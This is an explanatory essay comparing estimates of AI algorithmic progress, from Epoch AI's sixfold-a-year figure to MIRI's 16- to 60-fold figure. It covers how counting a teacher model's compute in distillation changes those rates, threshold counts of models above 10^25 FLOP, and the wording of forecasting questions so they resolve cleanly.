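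Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 179 models' scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute of the final run, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama generations, since models in one generation share the same methods. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

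The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives fourfold progress a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The same equation implies that OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's methods. Some of the gain comes from GPT-5 generating longer reasoning when it answers, which takes compute that no training count includes.

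*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. Its author took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and found the models that had reached each score with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives a yearly rate for each score. The median rate was 16-fold, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

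The rates for individual scores range from twofold a year for a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold for a score of 45. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter argued that this range showed the method was unreliable and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. Leaving out both models reduced the weighted average to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

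Most of the gap between 6 and 60 probably comes from the methods. When Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same approach as MIRI's, they got rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and considered the approach too unreliable for their main result. MIRI's author replies that an estimate of k from three model families is no better supported. Both criticisms are fair, and neither study gives a precise rate.

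### How the estimates treat distilled models

Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate, because a teacher or a large amount of synthetic data can make a model more capable than its final training run alone would. They acknowledge that they can't do this reliably, since developers often don't disclose whether a model had a teacher. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Many recent models also trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text.

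Putting the distilled models back lowered the estimate only from about sixfold to about fivefold a year, probably because the study measures progress among the most capable models, and many of the known distilled models are smaller, weaker versions of those.

MIRI's author includes distilled models. Developers who want to match an existing model can use it, or others like it, as a teacher, so the author sees no reason to exclude the benefit unless the owner restricts access. Distilled models could matter more in this method because the model with the least compute sets the trend at each score, and a teacher can greatly reduce a student's own training compute.

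Neither study adds a teacher's compute to the student's total, so including distilled models counts the teacher's compute as zero. Excluding them avoids this problem when the teacher is known, but it also discards information about how little compute a student needs to catch up.

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student, trained partly on a trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B, matched its teacher a year after the teacher's release. A student that small might well fall short, but the same calculation applies to any student and teacher. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

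| What the student's total includes | Total | Apparent progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 53-fold |
| Also generating the text | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25-fold |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 5.3 × 10^24 | 7-fold |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10^25 | None |

If the teacher instead supplied probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, counting its forward passes would reduce the gain to threefold. If matching it took two years instead of one, the yearly rates in the table would be 7, 5 and 2.7, and the last row would show no progress.

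If a student model's compute total includes all of its teacher's training, the student can show algorithmic progress only by surpassing the teacher. Suppose GPT-5's final run took half as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Counting only GPT-5's own training, its methods would be 56 times as efficient by the estimate from the capability scale. If GPT-4.5 had been its teacher and all of GPT-4.5's training also counted, the figure would be about 19 times.

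### Catching up and advancing the frontier

For a forecast of how soon a rival could match an existing model, the right figure in the example is 25 if the rival has to generate the text and 53 if it can download the text. Both figures leave out the teacher's training because the rival doesn't have to repeat it. If the rival has no access to a suitable teacher, both figures are too high, and a rate measured on models trained without teachers is a better guide.

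The choice of rate can change the forecast by more than a year. A rival with 10^24 FLOP would need a 38-fold improvement to match a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That takes two years at sixfold progress a year, 16 months at the MIRI median, and 11 months at the weighted average.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the speed of catching up matters for safety. If algorithmic progress is fast enough, novices will have enough compute to train models that can help them make biological weapons soon after leading models gain that ability. A forecast of this danger should include distillation, because novices would use any teacher model they could get. But a rate measured on distilled models would be misleading if the owners of the first dangerous models kept them secret.

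Unlike a developer that is catching up, one advancing the frontier has no better model to learn from. It can still use its previous model to write and select training data, so the forecast should include the compute for that work, as well as the compute for training any larger model built mainly as a teacher. Applying a rate from catching up would greatly overstate progress at the frontier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute. Replacing the sixfold rate with the 60-fold rate from catching up would give 300-fold.

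Even the lower rate may not apply equally to small and large models. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that save more compute as the training run grows. Among the innovations it tested, those that worked equally well at every size gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. If so, a developer with a small budget would benefit less from better methods than the average suggests, and frontier progress could slow if training runs stopped growing.

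Distillation can also affect estimates of how fast models become cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate of about threefold a year but attributes most of it to companies distilling ever-better models into small ones. A forecaster who applied that rate to training new frontier models would be assuming that gains that depend on a better teacher are available without one.

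### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

A forecast of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP depends first on which models are eligible. Epoch AI projects the number of notable, publicly announced models that involve a new training run and have enough information for a compute estimate. It warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projection. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios differ in the investment in the largest run, the number of models released each year and how many of them come close to the largest, but not in what counts as training compute.

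The current count of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain too. Epoch AI had identified 33 by mid-2025, and it found another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. Of the 33, eight have no numerical estimate and twelve have estimates no higher than 2.2 × 10^25, so an error of the size typical for estimates based on test scores could put those twelve below the threshold.

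Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model, is on the list even though its developer reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI put the model at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. This inference would not hold if Inflection-2.5 had better training methods or a teacher model.

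Adding the compute for teachers' forward passes would move some models over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Llama 4 Maverick would be one of them if its total included all the passes in which Behemoth supplied probabilities. Adding the teachers' training compute would raise the count much more, since every student of a model above the threshold would also be above it. If each of the 33 models above the threshold had two students otherwise below it, the count would triple to 99 with no new large training runs. It could rise much further if it included every small model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's text.

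Counting fine-tuned versions separately would have a similar effect. Epoch AI treats all variants of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, although each variant's training compute includes the compute used to train the original parameters. A projection made under that rule can't predict how many models a law covers if the law treats the variants as separate models.

### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

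Forecasting questions need terms that let someone decide the answer after the deadline. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. From the estimate of 20-fold progress, MIRI's author predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used to reach a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent range of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

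The prediction specifies a date, a score and a range, but not a version of the index, although the author expected the index's benchmarks to change. If a harder version lowered every model's score, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp might no longer reach 65.

The prediction also doesn't specify whether to count a teacher model's compute. Suppose a student reached the score after 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of its own training, partly on a trillion tokens from a teacher with 37 billion active parameters. Counting the compute used to generate those tokens would raise the student's total to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still within both ranges. If the teacher had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, counting that as well would raise the total to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, outside both ranges.

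Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 has an unclear baseline. If GPT-6 had taken 10^26 FLOP, it would have exceeded the 6.4 × 10^25 listed for GPT-4.5 but not the lowest hardware-based figure of 1.2 × 10^26. Fixing a number in advance avoids this. A question about final runs could ask whether, on 15 January 2028, Epoch AI's database will list any model released before that year with an estimate of at least 10^27 FLOP. It would need a few more terms:

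- The listed central estimate decides the answer, even if its margin of error includes the threshold. A model with no estimate doesn't count.
- The total covers the model's own pre-training and post-training. It excludes teachers, synthetic data from other models, and experiments.
- If the database includes something else in a model's figure, the question states whether to adjust the figure or accept it.
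- Corrections after 15 January don't change the answer.
- If the database no longer exists, a named person or organisation applies the same rule to public information.

The third term matters because a database doesn't always follow one rule. Epoch AI's estimates are supposed to include post-training, but MIRI's author found that the calculations usually left it out. The fourth matters because estimates can contain large errors. Early versions of the MIRI analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, partly because of incorrect compute figures for two small models.

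A question with these terms is about what Epoch AI will publish, which isn't quite the same as what developers will do. If companies stop disclosing details, the answer could be no even after several runs above 10^27. Forecasters would have to estimate the chance of disclosure as well as the growth of compute. A question about actual compute avoids that problem but may never resolve.

A question about catching up should also fix the test version and limit how much compute a model may use to answer. Otherwise, a developer could reach the target score by running a model for longer on each answer. It would help to ask the question twice, once for all models and once excluding models whose developers have said they used a teacher or another model's synthetic text. Some developers won't disclose this, so the second question would still include some distilled models.
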